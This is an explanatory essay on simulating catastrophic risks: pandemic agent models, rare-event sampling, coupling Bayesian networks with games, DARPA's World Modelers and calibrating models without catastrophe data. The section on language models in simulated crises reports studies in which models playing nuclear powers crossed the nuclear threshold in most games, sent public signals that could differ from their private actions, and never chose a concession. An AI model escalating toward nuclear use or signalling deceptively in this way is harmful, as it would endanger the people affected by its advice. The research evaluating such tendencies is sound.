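In a pandemic model the agents are people, with attributes such as age, household, workplace and stage of infection. The time step is usually a day. People meet others at home, at work and elsewhere, and some of these contacts pass on the infection. Those who fall ill may stay at home.

Suppose a laboratory leak infects one worker, and each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. If half of them infect two people and half infect three, every leak grows into an epidemic. If one person in ten infects 25 others and the rest infect nobody, the average is still 2.5, but about 91% of leaks die out without intervention.

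A limit on gatherings that stops anyone from infecting more than ten people changes nothing in the first version, but in the second it lowers the average number of people each case infects from 2.5 to 1, and every outbreak eventually dies out. A model that tracks only this average can't represent the difference, which is a good reason to simulate individuals.

The order in which the program runs each day's events can also determine whether a simulated outbreak becomes a pandemic. Suppose people are infectious for five days, infect an average of 0.5 people a day, and notice symptoms on the third day. If the program isolates them before that day's contacts, each infects an average of one other person, and the outbreak dies out. If it isolates them after the contacts, each infects an average of 1.5, and the outbreak can grow into an epidemic.

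Simulating eight billion people individually takes a lot of computing power, so a modeller may let each agent represent many people. If an agent represents 1,000 people, the smallest possible outbreak has 1,000 cases, so the model can't simulate leaks that die out early, as most do. The modeller can instead simulate individuals until an outbreak is large and then switch to groups.

### Language models in simulated crises

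In all these models, a programmer writes the agents' rules, but a language model can replace the rules for some agents. The program describes the situation in words, the language model returns an action, and the program carries it out. Such an agent can respond to situations that no rule covers, which makes it attractive for simulating leaders in a crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with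 a more aggressive one, and only the affected side was told that this was an accident.

Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

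GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On an escalation scale that ends at 1,000, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the comparison can't fully isolate their effect. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the "madman" behaviour that Payne attributes to Gemini may come from the role it was given.

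*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions rather than whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put every prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

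In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The average nuclear share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the nuclear share by up to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be appropriate, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

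Models appeared much more willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's tournament than in the benchmark. In the benchmark, no model chose actual nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. At 1.9% a turn, a model would use nuclear weapons in about 26% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. Payne's models crossed the nuclear threshold in 64% to 86% of games, and GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The gap may arise because models behave differently in a crisis that builds over many turns than when they answer a single question.

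### Can language models stand in for leaders?

Unlike these two studies, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. It used four crisis exercises that instructors had run with MBA students at American universities, and gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

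Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time. The second-round agreement is about what we would expect from chance. Part of the drop may be because the published prompt asks a model for both rounds at once, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before starting the second. We also don't know how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, and MBA students may choose differently from heads of government.

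The models in this study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning, whereas Payne's models never made a concession. A platform builder would expect quite different leaders depending on which of the two papers they had read.

Small changes in wording can also change the result. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 copies of a language model repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points for matching a partner. The original instructions ask the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. When the instructions addressed the model as the player instead, the share of runs that settled on the letter M rose from 35% to 100%, and the copies reached agreement three times as fast. The other changes tested, such as showing the history as a story instead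 of a table, had effects no larger than random noise.

Someone rebuilding the simulation could easily miss that instruction. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations that use language models and found that none fully specified its main request to the model. They propose extending ODD to cover the exact prompts, the model's version, settings and memory, and how the program turns an answer into an action.

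Real leaders are also sensitive to how advisers frame a question, but nobody has shown that language models respond to framing in the same way. If rewording a prompt doubles the simulated risk of war, we can't tell whether real leaders would react similarly or only the model does. Differences between models also make it hard to compare policies. Replacing ERNIE with GLM raises the nuclear share by 15 points, so if a new hotline lowered it by 3 points with one of them, we would want to see the same effect with several other models before trusting it.

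The first reason to use language models is that a program can run hundreds of games with them, whereas crisis exercises with professionals need expert facilitators and a lot of the participants' time. Hand-written rules are arbitrary too, as the rule about cutting a month of tests shows.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because users can control their tendency to escalate. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play eight nations over 14 simulated days, with ten runs per setting. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. An added instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut it by 57%.

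These results are encouraging for an official who wants cautious advice, but less helpful for a simulation. The modeller has to decide how prone to escalation the leaders should be, and the results don't show which prompt is most realistic.

Language models seem most useful for suggesting moves that the rule writers missed. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) suggests using them to draft candidate rules, but warns that they may invent facts or narrow the range of models people consider. If language models play leaders, a platform should run several of them with several prompt wordings and publish the whole range of results.

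### How many runs a rare catastrophe needs

If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 per run, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all in 1,000 runs. The relative standard error is the typical size of the random error as a share of the true probability *p*. To bring it down to *r*, we need this many runs:

*n* = (1 − *p*)/(*p* × *r*²)

Estimating a catastrophe probability of *p* = 0.001 with a relative error of 10% takes 0.999/(0.001 × 0.01) = 99,900 runs. Since we don't know *p* in advance, a practical rule is to keep running the model until about 100 catastrophes have occurred.

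Each parameter setting needs its own 99,900 runs, so testing 200 settings takes about 20 million runs. Even then, we could not reliably distinguish a policy that leaves the probability at 0.001 from one that cuts it to 0.0008, because the difference is only 1.5 standard errors.

Slow models can't run this many times. The disaster simulation NPS1 would take about 410 years for a single setting. Payne's models wrote around 37,000 words per game, so 99,900 games would produce 3.7 billion words. A surrogate model can help, as can two methods that make the rare event appear more often in the simulation.

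Importance sampling makes dangerous events more likely in the simulation and then corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 0.1, so its probability is 0.001. If we simulate each failure with a probability of 0.5, the catastrophe happens in 12.5% of runs. Each failure is then five times too likely, so we count each simulated catastrophe as (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008 of a catastrophe. The estimate is 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.001, which matches the true probability, but reducing the error to 10% now takes only 700 runs.

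The corrections can become very large over long periods. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 0.1 a year and we simulate it as 0.5 for 30 years. A run with no accidents then has to count as (0.9/0.5)³⁰, or about 46 million, runs. Such a run has a 4% probability in the original model but would almost never appear in the altered one. If some catastrophes happen without any accident, the estimate will probably miss them. The modeller should therefore raise only the probabilities that matter for the catastrophe, and only for as long as necessary.

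Splitting copies the runs that come closest to catastrophe, without changing the model's probabilities. Suppose the stages are a crisis, limited nuclear use and all-out war, and each has a probability of 0.1 given the one before. We start 2,700 runs, and about 270 reach a crisis. We save those states and start 2,700 new runs from them with fresh random numbers, then do the same with the runs that reach limited nuclear use. Multiplying the three observed fractions gives an estimate of about 0.001 for the probability of all-out war. This takes 8,100 partial runs, and under ideal conditions the standard error is 10% of the estimate.

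In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share a history and some crises are more dangerous than others. Splitting also works badly if a catastrophe can skip the stages, for example if a false alarm leads straight from calm to all-out war. The saved state has to contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including the memory of any language model that plays a leader.

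None of these methods reduces structural uncertainty. Suppose we put the AI race into a larger simulation, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 if hubs collect a prize from every race and 0.004 if we divide their payoffs by the number of neighbours (both figures are invented). With 99,900 runs of each version, the standard errors are 0.0001 and 0.0002. A hundred times as many runs would make both errors ten times smaller, but the estimates would still differ by a factor of four. It would be better to divide 100,000 runs among ten versions of the model. Each estimate near 0.001 would then have a standard error of about 32%, which is small enough to reveal a fourfold difference.

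## Joining the three models

A coupling is a rule for turning one model's output into another model's input. The first section used a simple one, in which accident frequencies from 2,000 simulated runs became two entries in a Bayesian network. A network can also guide each agent's decisions, a simulation can contain a game or supply its payoffs, and a single diagram can hold both probabilities and strategies. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in small models and seldom for catastrophes.

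### A Bayesian network inside each agent

In the model of forty laboratories, each ministry has a fixed probability of signing a treaty after an accident. A Bayesian network could replace this number with a judgement based on evidence. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is racing, and a certain kind of leaked memo has a 40% chance of appearing if the rival is racing and a 10% chance if it isn't. One memo raises the ministry's estimate to 63%, and a second, independent memo raises it to 87%. The ministry might be programmed to demand inspections once its estimate passes 80%.

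*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) introduced NormAN, a framework that joins agents and networks in a similar way. A Bayesian network describes the subject under discussion, and the agents exchange individual arguments for and against a claim about it. Assaad and colleagues built NormAN because in most models of how opinions spread, agents pass on only their opinions, without any reasons.

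Agents need to share their reasons as well as their probabilities, because they may have the same source. Suppose two allies each tell the ministry that they put the chance of a race at 63%. If the ministry assumes that each ally relied on a separate, independent memo, it reaches an estimate of 87% and demands inspections. If the allies pass on the memo itself, the ministry can see that they both have the same one, and its estimate stays at 63%.

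A small Bayesian network has few possible inputs. Ten kinds of yes/no evidence, for example, have 1,024 combinations. The program can solve the network once for each combination and look up the answers during the run, which is faster than solving it for every agent in every month.

A harder problem is that leaders may not reason like this. Assaad and colleagues chose Bayesian rules as a standard for how people should weigh arguments, but a government may ignore unwelcome evidence. Machine learning can sometimes infer agents' rules from data instead. *Innovations in Integrating Machine Learning and Agent-Based Modeling of Biomedical Systems* (Sivakumar, Mura and Peirce, 2022) reviews this approach for models of cells, tissues and epidemics, but there is far less data on governments close to nuclear war.

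### Simulations that fill a network's tables

To fill one row of a conditional probability table, the modeller sets the parent variables to that row's values, runs the simulation many times and counts the outcomes. With 1,000 runs, an estimated probability of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The table for a variable with five yes/no parents has 32 rows and would need 32,000 runs, so it makes sense to simulate only the tables where interaction between agents matters and ask experts to estimate the others.

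The network can also connect models that different teams build. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, published in 2015, outlines such a system for food poverty in Britain, with a separate probabilistic model of the supply chain for each category of food. Together these models would forecast the cost of a typical food basket for different kinds of poor household.

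*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes a dynamic Bayesian network with 16 variables for the same problem. Its builders started from the outcomes policymakers cared about, health and education. They then added the variables that directly affect those outcomes, then the causes of those variables, and so on, checking each step with experts. Working backwards keeps out variables that cannot affect the outcomes. The builders also assumed that the arrows between variables stay the same over time, which is a much bigger assumption over forty years than over a few.

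### Surrogate models

Surrogate models make it practical to try thousands of policies, but a surrogate that imitates the slow simulation well may stop doing so when a policy changes. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, tested this on a simulated epidemic. People occupy the squares of a grid, catch a disease from their neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. A lockdown sets the infection rate to zero for a few time steps.

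Dyer and colleagues built three kinds of surrogate, which tracked only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. One used standard epidemic equations, one used a neural network, and one combined the two. They trained each kind twice, first on runs without lockdowns and then on runs with and without them. Both training sets covered many infection rates, but only the second included runs in which the rate changed partway through.

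On new runs that included lockdowns, training on the mixture reduced the surrogates' average squared error by a factor of 14 for the neural network, 5.5 for the combined model and 2.7 for the equations. In one case, a combined model trained without lockdowns predicted that imposing one would temporarily increase infections. A government relying on that surrogate might have rejected a policy that worked in the full simulation.

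Training on lockdowns made the surrogates less accurate on runs without them. The error on those runs rose by about 40% for the two surrogates with neural networks and more than fourfold for the surrogate that used only the equations. Dyer and colleagues call this a minor drop in accuracy, which is fair only for the two with neural networks.

The training runs should therefore cover every kind of policy that the platform will compare, including policies that start or stop midway. Dyer and colleagues also point out that a low average error doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular policy. If a surrogate has an error of 1 on each of 99 policies and 50 on the hundredth, its average error is only about 1.5.

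Rare catastrophes create a similar problem. If one run in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, a surrogate that never predicts catastrophe is right 99.9% of the time. The modeller can use importance sampling or splitting to add more catastrophic runs to the training set, weighting the runs to correct for the oversampling. The modeller should also measure the surrogate's errors on catastrophic runs separately.

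### Games inside a simulation

Wang, Ge and Comber (2025), in *Modelling emergent pedestrian evacuation behaviors from intelligent, game-playing agents*, simulate 2,000 people trying to leave a crowded space. At each step, a game-playing evacuee scores the neighbouring squares and usually moves to the best one. The score is the square's closeness to the exit plus the comfort that the evacuee expects there. If each of *N* people nearby might move to the square with probability *p*, the formula is:

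expected comfort = Σ C(*N*, *n*) *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)^(*N*−*n*) × comfort(*n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* people out of *N*. Comfort is 1 with up to two people on the square, 0.51 with three, 0.07 with four and 0 with five or more. If *p* is 0.5, expected comfort is 0.82 with four people nearby and 0.28 with eight. Moving one square closer to the exit adds less than 0.02 in the open layouts, so these evacuees will make long detours to avoid a crowd.

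Evacuation was faster with more people playing the game if there were several reasonably wide routes, but a larger share of players could slow it down in the narrowest bottlenecks, where there was no alternative route.

Wang and colleagues say that their agents seek a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium between players who lack some information about each other, but the model never solves for one. In an equilibrium, *p* would follow from the neighbours' own best choices, but the model sets it to a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. The evacuees' beliefs also can't all be right. A neighbour with eight open squares around it can move to only one, so the probabilities of it moving to each square can't average more than one in eight.

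The difference between an assumed belief and an equilibrium can be large. Suppose 100 people must choose between two corridors. The short one takes 10 seconds and the long one 30, plus half a second for each person in the corridor. If everyone assumes the crowd will split evenly, they expect the short corridor to take 35 seconds and the long one 55. They all choose the short corridor, and it takes 60 seconds.

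In equilibrium, 70 people take the short corridor and 30 take the long one, and either route takes 45 seconds. A program can find this equilibrium by letting a few people switch at a time until nobody can gain by switching. The same test works for any game inside a simulation. The program tries each agent's other choices while keeping everyone else's fixed, and checks that none of them raises that agent's payoff.

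### Games estimated from a simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates a game's payoffs by simulation. It has to cover every combination of strategies, and there can be too many to run. If each of forty laboratories can be safe or unsafe, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. But if the laboratories are interchangeable, only the number of unsafe ones matters, which leaves 41 cases to simulate.

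Random error in the estimated payoffs can also create a false equilibrium. In Han and colleagues' table, a safe team facing a safe rival can raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by switching to unsafe development. But the 60 is an average, based on a 40% chance of 150 and a 60% chance of nothing. If an analyst estimates it from only 100 simulated races, there is about a 9% chance that the estimate will fall below 50, which would wrongly make universal safety look like an equilibrium. With 1,000 races, the chance of this error is negligible.

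*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* compares this method with others on farming and fishing in the Amu Darya river basin in Central Asia. Each farmer decides every year how many fields to irrigate, which leaves less water for farmers downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. The study ran the same simulated river, crops and fish for 100 years with four ways of choosing the farmers' actions:

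- fixed rules based on past harvests and expected water
- a language model playing each farmer
- a language model that identifies the games between farmers and chooses their strategies
- games that an expert has corrected, with equilibria from a standard game-solving program

The language model that set up the games identified one between neighbouring farmers over water and another among all the farmers over fish. The different approaches to decision-making produced very different collective behaviour in the same environment. Changing the payoffs in the expert's version by taxing harmful behaviour also influenced the farmers more effectively than prompting a language model to be, for example, altruistic. A platform builder who tests only one way of modelling decisions would miss this source of structural uncertainty.

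### One diagram for probability and strategy

An analyst can put a Bayesian network and a game in one diagram instead of passing numbers between them. *From inference to influence* (Vonk, 2026), a doctoral thesis on security, does this by extending the influence diagram. A multi-agent influence diagram combines the chance variables of an ordinary Bayesian network with each player's decisions and payoffs.

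The analyst supplies probability tables for the chance variables. Solving the game gives each player a strategy, which supplies the tables for that player's decisions, and the diagram then works as an ordinary Bayesian network. If the arrows represent causes whichever strategies the players choose, the diagram is a causal game, and the analyst can calculate what would happen if someone forced a player's decision.

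Vonk's example is about deterrence. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it sends either an explicit warning or a vague one. The payoffs depend on the defender's strength and on whether the adversary attacks:

| | Defender's payoff | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a strong defender | 0 | −1,000 |
| Attack on a weak defender | −1 | 1 |
| No attack | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, strong defenders send explicit warnings and weak ones send vague warnings, while the adversary attacks only weak defenders, whatever the warning. An explicit warning therefore indicates strength but doesn't deter attacks. An analyst who sees one can infer that the defender is strong and expect a payoff of 1. But if allies force every defender to send explicit warnings, the half that are weak will still be attacked and get −1, so the average payoff is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

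This calculation keeps the players' strategies fixed after the intervention. If a government announces a policy in advance, the other players may change their strategies, and the analyst has to solve the game again. Vonk notes that this requires a more refined diagram, which a platform comparing public treaties would normally need.

Vonk also warns that it can be hard to tell chance from choice. In the example, the defender's strength is a chance variable, but a state with time to build more weapons can choose to become stronger. Over several decades, many conditions that seem to be background result from decisions.

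The main obstacle is size. Vonk's small deterrence game already has eight equilibria. Forty laboratories making one decision a year for forty years would add 1,600 decisions to the diagram. A more practical approach would be to use a causal game for a few government decisions and simulate the laboratories separately.

### World Modelers

The American defence research agency DARPA tried to join models on a much larger scale. Its *World Modelers* programme aimed to connect dozens of models through thousands of pathways and produce projections within weeks or even hours, according to the programme's official page. The questions would usually concern the next one to five years, and the first topic was food insecurity.

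Several teams have built parts of such a combined model. *DARPA World Modelers*, from the American research organisation AIR, describes 13 models of food security and conflict in East Africa, designed so that one model's output could inform another. For example, predicted crop yields helped predict malnutrition. *Linking agriculture, household and transport modelling for national food security*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a platform that joins models of crops, rangeland, households and supply chains, and can test the effects of events such as road closures and pest outbreaks. Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning* describes a project that ran from December 2018 to February 2022 and produced a platform for research analysts.

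Analysts were to use the programme's models through an interface called Causemos. Husain, Proulx and colleagues (2021), in *A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling*, tested it with twenty East African analysts over five days. Software had already extracted causal statements from 40,000 documents, for example that higher food prices reduce access to food. The analysts could search these statements and assemble a causal diagram in 30 to 60 minutes, instead of spending weeks reading.

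Ten analysts commented on the system's usefulness, but nine reported difficulties or frustrations, such as missing concepts and ambiguous links. Four mentioned barriers to trusting it. Husain and colleagues collected only opinions, so the test didn't measure the diagrams' accuracy.

Causemos also ranks its suggestions by the number of supporting statements. This favours links that many documents mention, but the most important links in an unprecedented catastrophe may appear in very few. Each link shows only whether two variables move in the same or opposite directions, so somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

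Six searches in October 2026 found no evaluation of the whole programme, and the accounts by AIR and CSIRO give no accuracy figures. Even if each model were accurate on its own, the joined models might not be. For example, a model might predict malnutrition well from recorded harvests, with malnutrition rising by 1.5% for every 1% fall in the harvest. Given a forecast harvest that is 20% too low, it would overestimate malnutrition by about 30%. The joined models therefore need to be tested together, using each other's forecasts as inputs.

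World Modelers shows that teams can connect models of different physical and social processes. But these accounts describe no game-theoretic component, and the programme's usual horizon was far shorter than several decades.

### A combined example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A game sets the AI developers' payoffs, and regulation fines them for skipping safety precautions. With the payoffs in Han and colleagues' table, an average fine of more than 20 a round would be enough for safe development to spread in a large population. This example has only forty developers, and inspectors miss some violations, so the outcome varies from run to run.

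In an agent-based simulation of the developers, development is unsafe in 20% of runs with regulation and 70% of runs without it. Experts put the probability of regulation at 0.4, so the overall probability of unsafe development is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.50. The experts also estimate that the probability of a catastrophe in any decade is 20% if development is unsafe and 1% if it is safe.

These numbers go into a Bayesian network with arrows from regulation to conduct and from conduct to catastrophe. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 10.5% per decade. The risk over four decades also depends on how conduct in one decade is related to conduct in the next.

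If the program draws regulation and conduct afresh each decade, the risk is 1 − 0.895⁴, or 35.8%. If the first decade's conduct persists, the risk is 59.0% in an unsafe future and 3.9% in a safe one, for an average of 31.5%. We can repeat both calculations with regulation certain:

| | Fresh draw each decade | Conduct persists |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation has probability 0.4 | 35.8% | 31.5% |
| Regulation is certain | 17.9% | 15.0% |

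Regulation cuts the risk roughly in half in both columns. But that result depends on several details of how the models fit together, and a mistake in any of them can go unnoticed because the software will still produce a plausible percentage.

### Faults in the connections

The simulation may show that unsafe developers tend to stay unsafe, but a table that stores only "50% unsafe per decade" loses this dependence over time. Drawing each decade independently from the table then overstates the probability of at least one catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points. Persistence lowers that probability because it concentrates the danger in the same futures, and a second catastrophe in a future that already has one doesn't add to it.

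Modelers can check for this fault by comparing whole histories from the simulation with those from the network. Development should be unsafe in all four decades in 50% of histories if conduct persists, but in only 6% if the program draws it afresh each decade. If the simulation's figure falls between these, the network needs an arrow from each decade's conduct to the next. For example, if conduct has a 90% chance of carrying over to the next decade, the four-decade risk is 32.8%.

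An accident can lead to regulation, which makes further accidents less likely. To keep the Bayesian network free of loops, a modeller may delete the arrow from accidents to regulation. The diagrams in Causemos have no loops either, even though Husain and colleagues list feedback among the things modellers of complex systems need to describe.

If regulation either exists from the start or never arrives, while conduct still varies from decade to decade, the four-decade risk is 34.8%. With the feedback loop restored, an unsafe decade without regulation has a 50% chance of a smaller accident that brings permanent regulation from the next decade, and the risk falls to 28.7%. The benefit of regulating at the start also shrinks, from 16.9 percentage points to 10.8, because in some futures regulation would arrive later anyway.

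To check whether the feedback matters, the modeller can run the simulation with it switched on and then off. If the results differ, the modeller should represent the feedback with a dynamic Bayesian network.

When teams join the models, they may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a whistleblower's report has a probability of 0.6 if development is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. The report should raise the probability of unsafe development from 50% to 75%, and the four-decade risk with persistent conduct from 31.5% to 45.3%. But if one team adjusts the simulation to reflect the report and another enters it in the network as new evidence, the probability rises to 90% and the risk to 53.5%.

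Clearing all the evidence from the network is a simple test for double counting. The probability of unsafe development should return to 50%. If it returns to 75%, the simulation already includes the report. The teams can prevent double counting by keeping a shared list of their evidence that records the one place where each item is used.

Expert estimates can cause the same double counting. If the experts lowered their 20% estimate of catastrophe because they expected regulation to reduce unsafe development, the network would count that benefit twice. The question they answer should therefore state that development is unsafe.

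**Mismatched time steps.** If a programmer enters the experts' per-decade probabilities as yearly ones, the four-decade risk with persistent conduct rises from 31.5% to 66.5%. Dividing them by ten is closer but still slightly too low, because a 2% yearly risk compounds to 18.3% over a decade, not 20%. The correct yearly probability is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%.

Running the joined model for exactly ten years tests the conversion. The risk should be 20% with development fixed as unsafe and 1% with it fixed as safe.

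This test doesn't check how often conduct can change. If a model with yearly steps redraws conduct every year instead of every decade, the four-decade risk rises from 35.8% to 37.1%, even if the yearly probabilities are correct. The modeller should run the joined model with two different step lengths and investigate any difference in the results that is larger than random error.

**Observation mistaken for intervention.** The 20% and 70% show the effect of regulation only if the modeller switched it on and off in otherwise similar runs. Suppose instead that regulation arose inside the simulation and the modeller sorted the runs afterwards. Public concern might have caused both the regulation and the safer conduct. If concern is equally likely to be high or low, the following numbers would produce the same 40%, 20% and 70%:

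| Public concern | Probability of regulation | Unsafe with regulation | Unsafe without regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| Low | 10% | 55% | 80% |

Nearly 88% of the runs with regulation have high concern, which is why so few of them are unsafe. A government that imposes regulation doesn't change how concerned the public was beforehand. To find the effect of imposing it, we have to weight the two levels of concern by how common they are in all runs:

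P(unsafe if we impose regulation) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.35

With persistent conduct, the four-decade risk under imposed regulation is 23.2% rather than 15.0%. Regulation therefore lowers the risk by 8.3 percentage points, half the reduction estimated from the sorted runs.

The error can also go the other way. If governments regulate mainly after accidents, the runs with regulation will include many of the most dangerous futures, so regulation may look useless or even harmful.

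To check whether it matters how regulation arises, modelers can assign it to some runs at random and compare the results with those from runs where it arose by itself. If the results differ, modelers should use the randomized runs to compare policies. They can use the other runs to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes.

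## Fitting the model when the catastrophe has never happened

The combined example used invented numbers, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe in a decade of unsafe development. In a real platform, the modeller would calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until its output fits recorded data. Nobody has data on a global catastrophe, so the modeller can only fit the model to smaller past events and make assumptions about the rest.

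### Why the usual methods fail

Statisticians usually fit a model using its likelihood, the probability that it would produce the recorded data with a given set of parameters. To calculate this for an agent-based model, we would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of random events that could have led to the same record. The forty laboratories can make more than a trillion different combinations of announcements in a single month, and each combination affects how much testing they do later.

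We can't estimate the likelihood by counting the runs that match the real record exactly, either. The laboratories announce about 20 results a year. Even if the record showed exactly 20 in each of ten years and the model had the right parameters, only about one run in 25 billion would match it.

Approximate Bayesian computation gets round this by accepting near matches. The simplest version has four steps:

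1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, which is the set of probabilities we give to the possible values before seeing the data.
2. Run the model once with that value.
3. Reduce the output to a few summary statistics, such as the total number of accidents.
4. Keep the value if these statistics are close enough to the real ones, and discard it otherwise.

After many repetitions, the values we have kept approximate the posterior, which is the set of probabilities given the data.

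Suppose three accidents occurred in ten years, and we initially consider yearly accident probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% equally likely. If we run the model 1,000 times with each value, about 57, 267 and 117 runs will have exactly three accidents. Keeping only those runs gives posterior probabilities of 13%, 60% and 27%. If we also accept runs with two or four accidents, we keep three times as many, but the posterior spreads out to 20%, 53% and 28%.

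The total also doesn't measure whether accidents cluster, which matters because, as we saw, persistence from one decade to the next changes the long-run risk. We would need another statistic to measure clustering, such as the longest gap between accidents. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview with applications to disease, calls matching summary statistics a "quite weak form of calibration", because many sets of parameters can usually match them.

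### Training a network to find the parameters

These older methods need a new simulation for every parameter value tested, often hundreds of thousands. Neural posterior estimation runs all the simulations before the fitting starts. The modeller draws perhaps 10,000 parameter sets from the prior and runs the model once with each. The modeller then uses these runs to train a neural network that takes a run's output and returns a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. Finally, the modeller gives the network the real history, and the network returns the posterior.

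Neural ratio estimation uses a classifier instead. Half of its training examples pair a parameter set with the output it produced, and the other half pair it with output from a different run. The classifier learns to estimate the probability *d* that a pair is genuine, and *d*/(1 − *d*) is the factor by which the data raise or lower the probability of those parameters. If *d* is 0.8 when a parameter set is paired with the real history, that set is four times as probable as it was under the prior.

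Both methods can work in rounds, concentrating later simulations on parameters that look plausible given the real history. This takes fewer simulations, but the trained network is then reliable only for that history.

*Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on a small model of an asset market, in which traders switch between forecasting rules according to how well each has performed. Each method had to recover four parameters from 100 time steps of simulated prices. Unusually, this model has a likelihood that we can calculate, so the researchers could compare each method's answer with a nearly exact posterior. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far we would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

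| Method | Simulations | Error, first setting | Error, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (kernel density estimation) | 150,000 | 0.690 | 0.304 |
| Neural posterior, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.477 | 0.154 |
| Neural posterior, hand-picked summaries | 10,000 | 0.336 | 0.306 |
| Neural ratio, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.241 | 0.164 |
| Neural ratio, hand-picked summaries | 10,000 | 0.299 | 0.291 |

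The neural methods did better than the older method in almost every case, with a fifteenth of the simulations. But in the second setting, they did better only when they learned their own summaries of the data. With hand-picked summaries, such as the mean and variance of the prices, they were about as accurate as the older method.

We can't compute the exact posterior for most agent-based models, so Dyer and colleagues recommend testing the fitting method with simulation-based calibration. We draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate a history with it, fit the model to that history, and see where the true value ranks among, say, 99 values drawn from the fitted posterior. If the method works, every rank should be equally common over many repetitions. In 5,000 repetitions with another market model, the ranks were spread almost evenly, but the estimates of one parameter tended to be slightly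 too low.

Even 10,000 runs are too many for a slow simulation such as the disaster model NPS1, which would need 41 years to complete them. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, repeated the asset-market test with 1,000 simulations, which would take NPS1 about four years. A second network learned to produce artificial summaries of runs, which supplied the other 9,000 training examples. In the first setting, the median error over ten training attempts was lower than that of the standard method with 10,000 simulations. In the second setting, the mean error fell but the median did not.

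The artificial examples may not account for all of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues added them and kept the rest of the method fixed, accuracy improved in nine of ten comparisons in the first setting but got worse in eight of ten in the second. They also used only one simulated history per setting.

In these asset-market tests, the "real" history came from the same model that the researchers were fitting, so the model was correct by construction. A catastrophe platform would have far more than four parameters, and its model would certainly be wrong in some respects.

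### The same history, different futures

Even a perfect fitting method can't distinguish between parameter sets that explain the data equally well. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) describes 100 pairs of parameters that fit the same epidemic about equally well. The study then simulated a policy that cut transmission by 60% one week after the first observed case. The resulting reduction in the final number of cases ranged from small to nearly 75%, depending on the pair.

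*A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (2020) cites a similar case from a dengue outbreak. Two sets of parameters fitted the data very well but predicted dramatically different effects from removing mosquitoes.

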